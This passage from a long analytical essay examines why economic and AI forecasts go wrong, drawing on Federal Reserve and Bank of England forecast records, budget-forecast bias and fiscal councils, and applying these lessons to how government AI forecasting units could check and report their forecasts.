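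The revisions also went in the same direction for years at a time. From 2002 to 2014 every estimate was too pessimistic, by 1.5 points on average. For the next five years the estimates were too optimistic. From 2021, through the surge in inflation, they showed slack when output was probably above potential. Today's figures are also estimates, so part of each "error" is a change in economists' views of something they still cannot observe.

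The most damaging error of this kind may have come in the 1970s. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1999 that misjudging the economy's capacity was the main cause of the Great Inflation, the long rise in US prices that ended in the early 1980s. Officials had not noticed that growth in this capacity had slowed, so they thought the economy had plenty of slack and kept interest rates too low.

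An invented example shows how the error grows. Potential output grows 4 percent a year for a decade, and then its growth slows to 3 percent. Actual output growth also slows to 3 percent, so the true gap stays at zero. Officials who still assume 4 percent think output is falling further below potential each year, and after five years they believe the economy has almost 5 percent slack. Inflation then rises, which should alert them to the mistake, but they can blame oil prices.

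Orphanides also tested whether a sensible rule would have protected them. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed this formula for the interest rate $i$:

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,g$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $g$ is the output gap, all in percent. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, fed it the data that officials had in the 1970s and got advice not very different from what they actually did. The rule halves any error in the gap and passes it on. Officials who saw 5 percent of imaginary slack would set the rate about 2.5 points too low, and the average error of 2002 to 2014 would make it 0.75 points too low.

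In *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy*, Orphanides and Williams (2003) argue that the misjudgements led to a series of policy errors in the same direction, which unsettled the public's expectations of inflation and made inflation worse. Other economists put more of the blame on officials' belief that they could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation.

Orphanides found that officials could measure changes in the output gap better than its level. *The quest for prosperity without inflation* (Orphanides, 2003) charts the gap and its changes as officials saw them from 1966 on, next to those implied by data from the end of 1994. According to Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, he had reported in 1999 that the errors in the changes were about a tenth the size of the errors in the level. He therefore wanted central banks to respond to changes in the gap. This removes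 most of the problem, but a change in the gap still depends on how fast potential output is growing.

### Which errors the forecasters could have avoided

Bernanke offers a rough test based on where errors come from. Forecasters can do little about errors caused by outside events such as energy prices, but if the errors come from a model or judgement that staff repeatedly fail to correct, the institution may need to hear from people who disagree with it.

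By this test, the energy part of the 2022 error was unavoidable, since gas traders had money at stake and were just as wrong. Missing the extra effect of export prices was probably unavoidable at first, because firms do not usually pass on costs so quickly, but the effect should have become visible within a few quarters.

The record up to 2021 contained no clear warning about the effect of wages on prices, but by 2023 inflation and wages had repeatedly exceeded the Bank's forecasts. The MPC then adjusted its forecasts, and its later errors would have been larger without the adjustment.

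The Bank of England's unemployment forecasts are the clearest case of avoidable error. In 2015 the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office reported that they tended to be too high. From 2015 to 2019, unemployment was still 0.4 percentage points below the forecasts made one year ahead and 1 point below those made three years ahead. Over the whole decade, a simple formula that used only past unemployment did better than the Bank up to a year ahead. The Bank did worse partly because a convention made its staff ignore what they probably knew. Their February 2021 forecast assumed that the government's furlough scheme would end on schedule, although most people expected an extension, which the government soon announced.

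Subtracting the average past error from new forecasts can make them worse. By 2019, the Bank's two-year wage forecasts had been 0.8 points too high on average. Lowering every later forecast by that amount would have increased the average error after 2021 from nearly 3 points to nearly 4. The earlier forecasts were too high partly because productivity grew more slowly than the Bank expected, and the later errors had other causes.

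### When the pace of AI changes

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz explain that some errors last much longer than others because the usual statistical methods eventually catch up with a one-time jump in an economy's capacity but can lag for years behind a change in its growth rate. Forecasters' stated margins of error do not help, because they are calculated as if the model were right and leave out the chance that the trend has changed.

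Much AI forecasting extends a growth rate, such as METR's for the length of tasks that AI can complete. An imaginary unit forecasts this length one year ahead, twice a year, and knows exactly what AI can do today. The true doubling time has just dropped from 7 months to 3.6, as METR's estimate has since its first report. With each new forecast, the unit moves its assumed pace, in doublings per year, a quarter of the way towards the true pace.

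| Forecast made | Doubling time the unit assumes | Outcome a year later, as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| At the change | 7.0 months | 3.1 |
| 6 months later | 5.7 months | 2.3 |
| 12 months later | 5.0 months | 1.9 |
| 18 months later | 4.5 months | 1.6 |
| 24 months later | 4.3 months | 1.4 |

Every forecast is too low, even though the unit responds to the evidence each time. If AI progress slowed instead, with the doubling time going from 3.6 months back to 7, the same unit would overestimate progress by the same multiples. A government expecting fast progress might then spend two years preparing for systems that did not arrive.

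It is tempting to conclude that the unit should adjust faster. That depends on how noisy its readings are. Suppose that the true pace shifts a little at random between forecasts, with variance $s^2$, and that each reading of the pace contains random noise with variance $v$. The best fraction $k$ by which to adjust then satisfies

$$\frac{k^2}{1-k} = \frac{s^2}{v}$$

Adjusting by a quarter is right if $s^2$ is one-twelfth of $v$, and by half if it is half of $v$. Adjusting by half would make the multiples in the table fall much faster, from 3.1 to 1.8 and then 1.3. But the unit would also react to noise, as Ajeya Cotra seems to have done when she raised her forecast for 2026 after one strong result. METR's record is too short to estimate $s^2$ well, since it contains perhaps one clear change of pace.

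Even the best possible forecaster will make a run of errors in the same direction after a large change in pace. Evaluators should be suspicious if the run lasts much longer than noise in the data can explain.

The output gap cannot be observed directly, but anyone can test an AI model within weeks of its release, so a wrong forecast of a test score does not last long. Forecasts are most likely to stay wrong for a decade when they concern things nobody observes directly, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research or adding to a country's productive capacity. Evidence on those arrives slowly, and forecasters can usually find another explanation for it, as officials could with inflation in the 1970s.

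### Checks that would catch a run of errors

Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a long record, the Bank's staff now also calculate the average error over a moving window of 16 quarterly forecasts. When they check many windows, a few will look bad by chance, so they require stronger evidence than they would for a single test. *Learning from forecast errors* reports that wage forecasts for one and two years ahead still fail this stricter test, with errors in one direction before the pandemic and in the other after it.

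This check is slow because the first error in a two-year forecast takes two years to appear, and filling the window with 16 errors takes nearly four more. By its 2026 evaluation, the Bank had only five errors from three-year forecasts made since August 2021. An AI unit could forecast three months ahead, every month, and fill a 16-error window in a year and a half. It would still need longer forecasts for policy, but a change in the pace of progress would show up first in the short ones.

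A unit can also check whether its forecast revisions are predictable. In the invented example, it raises its assumed pace by about 0.40 doublings a year, then by 0.30, 0.23 and 0.17. Anyone who saw the first three revisions could have predicted the fourth and told the unit to make a larger change straight away. The Bank's inflation forecasts passed this test over the decade to 2025, even though the later ones were too low on average, so a unit still needs to check its average errors.

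To find the cause of an error, Bank staff rerun an old forecast with the energy prices and interest rates that actually occurred, and see how much of the error disappears. An AI unit could do the same with spending on computing. If it had assumed that companies would double this spending and they tripled it, a rerun with the actual figure would show how much of the error came from that assumption. The rest would come from its beliefs about what the extra computing does. This works only if the unit keeps its old models and assumptions and records every manual adjustment. Bernanke wanted the Bank to have a system to track such judgements, and its staff say they intend to record them more systematically.

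To avoid building each forecast on the last, a unit could ask a few people once a year to make a forecast without seeing the current one. It could also publish two mechanical forecasts next to its own, one extending the trend over the full record and the other extending the trend over only the past year. If outcomes kept falling close to the second while the unit's own forecast stayed close to the first, its staff would have to explain why.

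Last, the unit could decide in advance how many misses in one direction will trigger a review. Five independent misses will all fall on the same side by luck one time in 16. Forecasts that cover overlapping periods share the same surprises, so only forecasts for separate periods should count. Collecting five of these takes five years with forecasts a year ahead, or 15 months with forecasts three months ahead.

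## How committees, politics and outside interests affect official forecasts

A review of a unit's errors is useful only if the reviewers know whose forecast was wrong. After analysts make an estimate, a committee may change it or a minister may prefer a different one, and some of the people giving advice may have a financial interest in the industry. Economists have measured how committees and ministers affect forecasts. The effect of outside interests is harder to measure, and senators are now arguing about it with the Federal Reserve.

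### What the committee did to the staff's forecast

From July 1979, members of the FOMC made their own forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth every February and July, and the Federal Reserve sent a summary to Congress. Members received the staff forecast about a week before they met, so they could have copied it. They also knew better than the staff how they intended to vote. In 2008 Christina and David Romer tested how well the committee used these advantages. They ran the same kind of regression they had used to compare the staff with private forecasters, with the committee's forecast in place of the private one.

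*A defence of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2009) reports the Romers' finding that the best prediction of inflation or unemployment put a weight of about 1 on the staff's forecast and about 0 on the committee's. The staff's forecasts also had smaller mean squared errors.

*Do central banks' forecasts take into account public opinion and views?* (Nunes, 2013) repeated the comparison and added the White House's forecasts. The table shows mean squared errors.

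| Forecaster | Inflation | Unemployment | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | 0.76 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| FOMC | 0.93 | 0.47 | 1.69 |
| White House | 1.26 | 0.61 | 2.45 |

The committee would have cut its mean squared error for inflation by 19 percent if it had copied the staff's forecasts. It did about as well as the staff on unemployment and slightly better on growth. The White House was the least accurate on all three.

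The Romers' inflation weights of 1 and 0 are less certain than they look. In Nunes's version, the committee's weight was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.40, so the plausible range runs from about −0.9 to 0.7. In a Minneapolis Fed interview, Christina Romer called the work "our first pass at this topic" and said the data were limited.

The Romers also found signs that the committee acted on its own forecasts. In July 1979 and February 1982 its inflation forecast was well above the staff's, and it set tighter policy than the staff forecast alone would have implied. In February 1991 its forecast was well below the staff's, and it set looser policy. The Romers suggested that the staff present policy options with a forecast for each, and that members choose among them without debating the forecasts.

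### Forecasts that may have been worst cases

Ellison and Sargent replied that the committee's published forecasts describe worst cases, not the outcomes members think most likely. In their account, members suspect that the staff's model is wrong in ways nobody can specify, so they look for a policy that would still work tolerably if it were. To find one, they give extra weight to outcomes that would do more harm.

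A simplified, one-period version shows how this works. Suppose the staff's forecast of inflation is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that officials want inflation of 2 percent. They multiply the probability of each outcome $x$ by a factor that grows with its distance from 2:

$$f_{\text{worst}}(x) \;\propto\; f_{\text{staff}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(x-2)^2}{2\theta}\right)$$

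The number $\theta$ measures how far officials trust the staff's model, and a lower value means more doubt. The new curve has its mean at

$$2 + \frac{\theta}{\theta - \sigma^2}\,(m - 2)$$

If the staff expect 3 percent with a variance of 1, officials with $\theta = 5$ will publish 3.25 percent, and officials with $\theta = 2$ will publish 4 percent. As $\theta$ falls towards 1, the worst case becomes infinitely bad and no policy looks acceptable, which control theorists call "neurotic breakdown".

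Ellison and Sargent built a fuller model along these lines, simulated 68 forecasts from it and ran the Romers' tests on the results. In the regression for inflation, the staff's forecasts had a weight of 1.22 and the committee's had a weight of −0.16. The committee's mean squared error was 27 percent higher than the staff's, close to the 23 percent in Nunes's real data. The simulated committee produced these results while behaving sensibly, so the Romers' findings cannot prove that the real committee behaved unreasonably.

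The unemployment forecasts are a problem for this defence. The real committee's inflation forecasts averaged 0.13 points above the staff's, as a worst case should, but its unemployment forecasts averaged 0.06 points below. Ellison and Sargent explain that low unemployment together with high inflation can signal years of trouble ahead. Their model reproduces both averages, but they chose two of its settings to fit those two numbers, so the match is weak evidence. They also admit that officials may not see their work this way.

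Nunes has a simpler explanation, which is that the committee's forecasts become public at once and members must defend them in Congress, while the staff's stay secret for five years. He found that the staff's inflation forecasts averaged 3.97 percent, the committee's 4.09 and private forecasters' 4.29, which put the committee nearly 40 percent of the way from the staff to the private view. Actual inflation averaged 3.74 percent. The committee was on the same side of the staff's forecast as private forecasters about three times in four.

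Worry about high inflation and deference to outside opinion would both have pushed the committee's forecast up. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because private forecasts were usually above the staff's when inflation was also higher than officials wanted. Nunes regards them as complementary.

An AI forecasting unit could avoid this confusion by publishing two separately labeled numbers, such as the date by which it expects a capability and an earlier date for which agencies should be ready. If it published only a compromise between them, evaluators could not score the forecast fairly. If its leaders moved its forecasts 40 percent of the way toward the view of outside experts, the forecasts would lose part of any information that only the staff had.

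Later evidence is more favourable to committees. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that members had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, most of all when the economy was weak or uncertain. They write that judgement can introduce psychological biases but may be especially valuable when events lack close precedents (quoted in Unassuming Economist, *The FOMC versus the Staff, Revisited*, 2018). Events in AI often lack them. Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, used software to measure mood and attention to risk in almost 40 years of meeting transcripts and staff documents. Members' comments about risks helped to predict extreme outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment. A good member may therefore contribute more by warning that something could go badly wrong than by changing the central forecast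 by a tenth of a point.

### Who owns the forecast

Researchers could make these comparisons only because the Federal Reserve keeps separate records of the staff's and the committee's forecasts. The Bank of England publishes only the Monetary Policy Committee's forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee increased or reduced the forecast errors after 2021.

Aikman and Barwell (2026) report in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* that academics and market economists have debated whether the staff should own the forecast. Bernanke's review of the Bank did not address the question.

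The advantage of committee ownership is that the people who set interest rates have to explain their decisions with a forecast they are willing to defend, and cannot blame the staff for it afterwards. It also did no obvious harm to accuracy, as the Bank's errors after 2021 were about the same size as private forecasters'. But several officials have to agree on one number, and the negotiation can hide a minority view that later proves right. The European Central Bank publishes a staff forecast that its council need not endorse. This protects the staff's forecast, but the council does not give outsiders one of its own.

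The simplest arrangement would be for an AI unit to file its analysts' estimate before any senior official sees it. Officials could still change the forecast before publication, and years later someone could check whether their changes had made it more accurate.

### Governments that forecast their own success

Central bankers usually have more protection from elected politicians than finance ministries do, so the effects of political pressure are easier to see in budget forecasts. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared the forecasts of 33 governments with what happened. The table shows how over-optimistic the forecasts were on average.

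| Forecast horizon | Budget balance (percent of GDP) | Growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, but an honest forecaster's errors should still average out near zero. Frankel thinks the greater uncertainty at longer horizons leaves more room for wishful thinking. The bias was also worse in booms. In the United States and Britain, the three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of the average deficit, so on average both governments predicted that their deficits would disappear.

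Euro countries had promised to keep their deficits under 3 percent of GDP, and this rule made their budget forecasts more biased than other countries'. In 2000 the Greek government forecast a deficit of under 2 percent for the next year, under 1 percent for the year after, and then a surplus. The actual deficits were 4 to 5 percent. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) reports that Greece then forecast the same steady improvement every year for a decade.

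Bad luck could explain some of this because the record includes the 2008 financial crisis, which nearly everyone missed. Frankel and Schreger therefore compared official forecasts with private ones made within two months of them, in up to 26 countries. Official forecasts were more optimistic, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. In forecasts two years ahead, governments overestimated growth by 1.24 points and private forecasters by 1.11, so private forecasters shared about nine-tenths of the governments' error. Governments overestimated the budget balance by 1.06 percent of GDP and private forecasters by 0.58 percent, so nearly half of the governments' error was their own.

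So government forecasts differed most from private ones on the figure governments had made promises about. But private forecasts are an imperfect benchmark. Unassuming Economist's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts?* summarises research on nine advanced economies from 1993 to 2013 in which private budget forecasts were typically too optimistic as well.

### Whether independent bodies help

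In 2000 Chile took the forecasts behind its budget away from politicians, and its budget forecasts then showed no optimistic bias, even in booms. Its forecasts a year ahead underestimated growth by 0.8 percentage points. One country's record is limited evidence. Many other countries have since set up fiscal councils, which are independent bodies that make or check official budget forecasts. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 at the end of 2024.

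In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, using the fact that countries created these councils in different years. They found that a council reduced errors in government forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. Metz and colleagues think that governments forecast more carefully when they expect to be embarrassed by others.

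Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion but was weaker. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found what they called "tentative" evidence that countries with councils had more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts. Frankel and Schreger (2012), in *Over-Optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, found that an independent national forecaster reduced the bias when a country was over the 3 percent limit, when the temptation to be optimistic was presumably strongest.

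Independence helps less when a forecaster relies on the government for information. Merola and Pérez (2014), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, compared the budget forecasts of 15 European governments from 1999 to 2007 with those of the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Elections influenced all the forecasts, but affected those of the two international bodies less. Merola and Pérez think these bodies picked up the governments' political bias while trying to learn what the governments knew about planned taxes and spending.

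The best such a body can do is to believe part of what it hears. Suppose a government's forecast differs from the outsider's for two reasons: genuine private information, with variance $v_i$, and political slant, with variance $v_s$. If neither leans one way on average, the outsider should move this fraction of the way to the government's number:

$$\frac{v_i}{v_i + v_s}$$

If the two variances are equal, the outsider should move halfway toward the government's forecast. Each point of slant the government adds then shifts the independent forecast by half a point, even though the outsider has done everything right.

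The Federal Reserve's staff had no budget targets to meet and did not publish their budget forecasts. *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC*, a study of those forecasts, reports little evidence of bias and finds that they contained useful information missing from the forecasts of the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Politicians can also put pressure on the people who measure outcomes. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US employment and consumer price figures. The July employment report had shown unexpectedly slow job growth and large downward revisions to earlier months. According to Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Trump accused her without evidence of manipulating the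 report. A year later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto as her successor. Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him.

Choosing a career economist may restore some trust. But agencies revise their figures routinely, and the next commissioner who faces a large downward revision will remember what happened to the last one. Economists also score inflation and unemployment forecasts against the bureau's figures, so any doubt about the figures extends to those scores.

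An AI unit would be more exposed to political pressure. The bureau has long-established methods and thousands of users who would notice a strange number. A new unit might be the only body with access to a model, and if its head were fired over an unwelcome test result, few outsiders could check who had been right. If the unit also measured the outcomes for its own forecasts, pressure on one number would distort both the forecast and the measured outcome.

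### The Federal Reserve's AI task force

Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has invited outsiders to challenge its thinking. In July it named the leaders of five task forces, who will work independently with help from its staff and report to the FOMC (Federal Reserve, 2026). Most of the leaders are professors or former officials. Three professors lead the task force on its bond holdings, and Thomas Sargent, who defended the FOMC's forecasts against the Romers' criticism, co-leads the one on inflation.

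The exception is the task force on productivity and jobs. Its leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, Microsoft's Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. At a Senate hearing on 15 July, Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, asked Warsh whether he would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a workers' representative. Warsh replied that one of the leaders was an academic, meaning Jones. Two weeks later he told reporters that he wanted "the best subject matter experts anywhere in the world", including people who might disagree, so that each panel could have a "family fight".

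Warnock and five other senators wrote to Warsh on 12 August (Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). They welcomed the study but argued that three leaders with financial ties to one industry cannot provide the disagreement Warsh says he wants. They asked him to add people who represent workers and have no such ties before the task force makes recommendations. Warsh does not seem to have replied publicly.

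Forecasters have good reason to use insiders, who see private data that statisticians don't have. Company leaders have also lately predicted AI's progress better than outsiders, if a little too optimistically. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports two claims made at a conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier, and Max Levchin, who runs the lender Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive. These claims are useful leads, but they are weak evidence about the average firm, and a company whose AI projects had failed would be less likely to announce it in front of the Fed chair.

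Andreessen invests in AI but made a modest forecast, saying that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by the technology's economic effects. In his view, regulation and weak competition protect health care, education and housing from rapid change, so AI may neither destroy many jobs nor raise growth much. The forecast may be right, but blaming regulation also suits an investor who would profit from less of it. A forecaster's interests can influence the explanation for a forecast as well as the number. Another speaker, the head of the hospital group Providence, slightly weakened Andreessen's explanation by saying that AI was saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

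Jones, the academic Warsh had mentioned to the Senate, was the task force's only economist. He was in the audience at a public discussion of its subject but did not speak. Andreessen said this was because Jones's employer, Anthropic, was preparing to go public.

Adding one outsider, as the senators ask, would change an agreed forecast less than they might hope. If three leaders all overestimate AI's effect on growth by one point and a fourth is unbiased, the average falls by only a quarter of a point, and the median is likely to move less. A representative of workers might also be biased, towards expecting more job losses. The outsider would be more useful with the right to publish a separate forecast. Warsh has asked all five task forces for recommendations by the end of 2026, but has warned that some may be late. Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces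 evaluating operations*, reports that Fed-watchers think he set them up to persuade his colleagues of changes rather than impose them. If so, the colleagues can ask for numbers before they agree.

### How each kind of AI unit would lean

**A ministry that promotes the industry** is much like a budget ministry. It will have announced targets for investment and growth, and the budget record suggests that its forecasts of them would be too optimistic, especially several years out and during a boom. It would probably be more accurate on subjects where it had promised nothing, such as test scores. Errors in its growth forecasts could be costly because finance ministries would use them. In Frankel's data, each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a percent of GDP, which in the United States would be around $150 billion a year. The ministry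 could easily copy Chile's remedy by taking its growth assumptions from an outside panel and explaining any departure from them.

**A defence department** has a reason to overestimate its rivals, because a bigger threat justifies a bigger budget. In the late 1950s the US Air Force greatly overestimated the number of long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. The Pentagon's AI committee must assess where rival countries are heading, and secrecy would keep outside critics from catching its mistakes. But Chinese companies release many of their best models, so outsiders could soon check a forecast of what those companies will release in the next year, though not a forecast of secret military systems. The department may also be too hopeful about its own projects, since it has to defend them to Congress.

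**A safety regulator** would lean towards early dates for dangerous capabilities, and might be right to. Suppose that each month by which it predicts a danger too late costs society $k$ times as much as each month too early. The best single date $d$ to announce is then the one for which the chance that the danger arrives earlier is

$$P(T < d) = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $T$ is the date of arrival. With $k = 4$, the chance is 20 percent. If the regulator's honest central estimate is 24 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months, it should announce about 17. It will then look alarmist four times in five. Ellison and Sargent cite Carlos Capistrán, who explained the Greenbook's periods of bias in the same way and thought that the staff's view of which error was worse had changed over time. The regulator should publish the 24 months alongside the 17, or a ministry might quote its record as proof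 that it cannot forecast.

A regulator that has approved an AI model may lean the other way, because it has a reason to expect no trouble from the model. Bank examiners similarly seem to have hesitated to give the largest banks the worst rating.

A unit that depends on companies for access faces the problem Merola and Pérez found in Brussels, and the direction of its bias would vary with the question. A company wants the government to believe that its next model will be very capable when it is raising money, but not dangerous when it is facing new rules. A unit relying on its briefings might therefore forecast benchmark scores that are too high and accident rates that are too low. Because these errors could cancel in an overall average, evaluators would have to score the two kinds of question separately.

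The formula for how much to believe a government's forecast also applies to a company's. The unit can believe more of what a company tells it if it runs some of the tests itself, because comparing the results with the company's claims shows how much slant to expect. That works only while the unit keeps its access. If companies can end their agreements at any time, the unit's staff will know that an unflattering forecast could end their access to inside information. A legal right to test models would remove that worry, although companies would still decide what to say in briefings.

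## Forecasts that depend on policy and influence behaviour

Even an AI forecasting unit with no political slant and a legal right to test every model could find its work awkward because it belongs to the government. AI's effects on a country depend partly on what the government does next, which an official forecaster cannot easily predict in public. People may also change their plans after reading an official forecast, and so change the outcome it predicts. Private forecasters face milder versions of both problems. Blue Chip's economists can predict the next rate rise without causing embarrassment, and readers don't take their numbers as a hint about the next law.

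### The interest rate inside the forecast

A central bank must assume something about its own interest rate to forecast inflation. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2009) compares three options: a constant rate, the path financial markets expect, and a path the bank's own committee chooses.

Most central banks began by basing their forecasts on a constant interest rate, which staff can assume without consulting anyone. This assumption stops making sense when everyone expects the rate to change. In early 2004 the Bank of England was hinting at higher rates while its forecasts assumed no change. That August it switched to assuming the path that markets expected.

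Bernanke found several faults in basing forecasts on market prices, although they look like a neutral choice. The Bank's staff average the prices over about three weeks, ending a week before the meeting, so the path is out of date when the committee votes. A decision that surprises traders makes it more so. Investors also charge a premium for risk, which can push the path above the rate that anyone expects. Taylor thinks this premium explains why rates in the Bank's recent forecasts were too high. Traders can also be wrong, and Coroneo notes that in 2010 and 2011 they expected the Bank to raise rates, but it did not.

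In theory the bank's own expected path should give the best forecast, since the bank knows what it intends. New Zealand adopted this approach first, and Norway and Sweden followed. But a committee may not agree on a path, and the public may take it for a promise. Coroneo cites evidence that committees may also feel bound by paths they have already announced. Some central banks have found ways around these problems. In Sweden the staff produce the path with a model, and in the United States each member of the Federal Reserve's committee publishes a separate projection. Coroneo suggests giving staff the whole forecast, including the path, so that officials can keep their intentions private.

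The choice of interest rate assumption may matter less for accuracy than the debate suggests. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* reports hardly any significant difference between forecasts based on different assumptions at the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank. One likely reason is that interest rates affect inflation slowly.

Assumptions about other parts of government can do more damage. The Bank's convention is to assume that ministers will do what they have announced and nothing else. In August 2022 nearly everyone expected the government to help households with their energy bills, but the Bank had to assume that it would not. It forecast inflation of about 13 percent and a long recession. The government capped bills the next month, and inflation ended the year at 10.8 percent. People at the Bank told Bernanke that they could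 appear to be pre-empting ministers if they forecast a policy before it was announced. An AI unit inside a ministry would feel this pressure more, because it would be forecasting the decisions of its own ministers.

### Fan charts and scenarios

Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish several conditional forecasts and put less emphasis on the central one. He also recommended dropping the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little public attention. In their place, the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) would choose a few scenarios to help explain each decision, such as a different path for interest rates or another jump in energy prices. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, the Bank said it would accept all twelve of his recommendations.

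Coroneo objected that scenarios and probabilities serve different purposes. A scenario can show what would happen if gas prices rose by half, but a policymaker also needs to know how likely such a rise is. Somebody also has to choose which risks to show, and may leave out one that turns out to matter. Adding more scenarios soon becomes confusing. Taylor gives an example from the Bank's April 2026 report, which combined assumptions about energy prices with others about how strongly wages and other prices would respond. Three versions of each make nine combinations, of which the Bank published three.

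The old charts were also better than their reputation, at least for inflation. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues found in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025) that the inflation charts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The charts for GDP growth did less well, and a purely statistical method judged extreme outcomes better than the charts did.

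The Bank has ended up with a mixture of central forecasts and scenarios. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that it would keep a central projection, add scenarios where they were useful and keep the fan charts "for now". In April 2026, after war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank published scenarios with no central forecast. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario". Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, defended the central forecast in a speech in June 2026. He argued that every scenario departs from some baseline, so a baseline exists whether or not the Bank publishes it, and that if the Bank doesn't publish one, others will supply their own. He also passed on a warning from Goodhart, a former member of the committee, that people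 shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as the forecast.

The Bank of England's central projection had returned by November, alongside two scenarios. The table shows some of the numbers from that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

| | Central projection | Adverse inflation scenario | Weaker demand scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation at end of 2027 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
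| Inflation at end of 2028 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Assumed interest rate at end of 2028 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Average interest rate path in the Bank's model, compared with the central projection | – | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points lower |

Every column uses the same interest rates, so the columns show outcomes without a policy response. The Bank would be unlikely to leave rates unchanged if inflation reached 5.5 percent, and the last row gives a rough estimate of its response, based on its model.

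The Bank still publishes fan charts, but their width now depends only on its past forecast errors, excluding those from the pandemic. The MPC no longer skews the fans up or down to show which way it thinks the risks lean. In September it said inflation was more likely to overshoot than undershoot, a judgement the November chart cannot show. Researchers can still use the charts to check whether the fans are wide enough, but no longer to check whether the committee was right about the direction of the risk.

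### AI forecasts that leave out the government

British officials have made a similar choice about AI. The Government Office for Science described the five futures in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) as "policy off", meaning that they leave out anything the UK government might do. The office acknowledged that this made all five futures difficult ones, and that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

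The 2026 edition keeps the rule, though GO-Science has added a more hopeful future for balance. The rule covers only the British government, which is sensible because a British department can change British policy but has to treat American policy as given. In "Take-Off", for example, the US government controls the best models through a partnership with its leading companies and gives close allies limited access months later, while China nationalises its AI industry.

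But leaving out new policy amounts to assuming that current policy continues. In "Transformation Economy", planning rules and high energy prices hold back British data centres. Parliament could change the planning rules next year, but the scenario in effect assumes that they stay as they are until 2030, just as central banks used to assume a constant interest rate. Leaving out new policy is also hard to do consistently. "Augmented Growth" depends on allied countries agreeing on safety standards, and it is difficult to see how they would do that without the British government taking part.

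The omission probably does little harm to forecasts of what the best models can do, since Britain has limited influence over that. It does more harm to forecasts of jobs and of how widely people use AI. GO-Science says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads governments to intervene, but it leaves that intervention out. The same rule would do far more harm to an American unit's forecasts, because most of the leading developers are subject to American law.

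Scenarios are also hard to check. The British government will have done something about AI by 2030, so if a scenario doesn't come true, its defenders can say that policy changed the outcome.

Numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose a unit thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on water supplies next year if nothing changes, and a 10 percent chance if the government makes water companies fix known software flaws quickly. It also thinks the government is 60 percent likely to introduce that rule. Its overall probability is

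$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.18$$

A minister deciding on the rule needs the two conditional forecasts, 10 with the rule and 30 without it. An insurer wants the overall forecast of 18. But if the unit published all three, anyone could work out that it put the chance of the rule at 60%, and report that the government's own forecasters expected it. A private forecaster could publish all four numbers without this problem. The unit could publish the two conditional forecasts and leave outside panels to predict what the government will do, much as the Bank of England uses the markets' expected path for interest rates in its forecasts.

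### When people rely too much on a public forecast

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that even an honest official forecast can do harm. In their model, everyone has some private information about the truth and also sees one public announcement. They want their decisions to be close to the truth but also close to other people's decisions, as investors do when they will later have to sell to other investors. Because everyone has seen the announcement, it is a good guide to what others will do. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, so its errors affect everyone's decisions.

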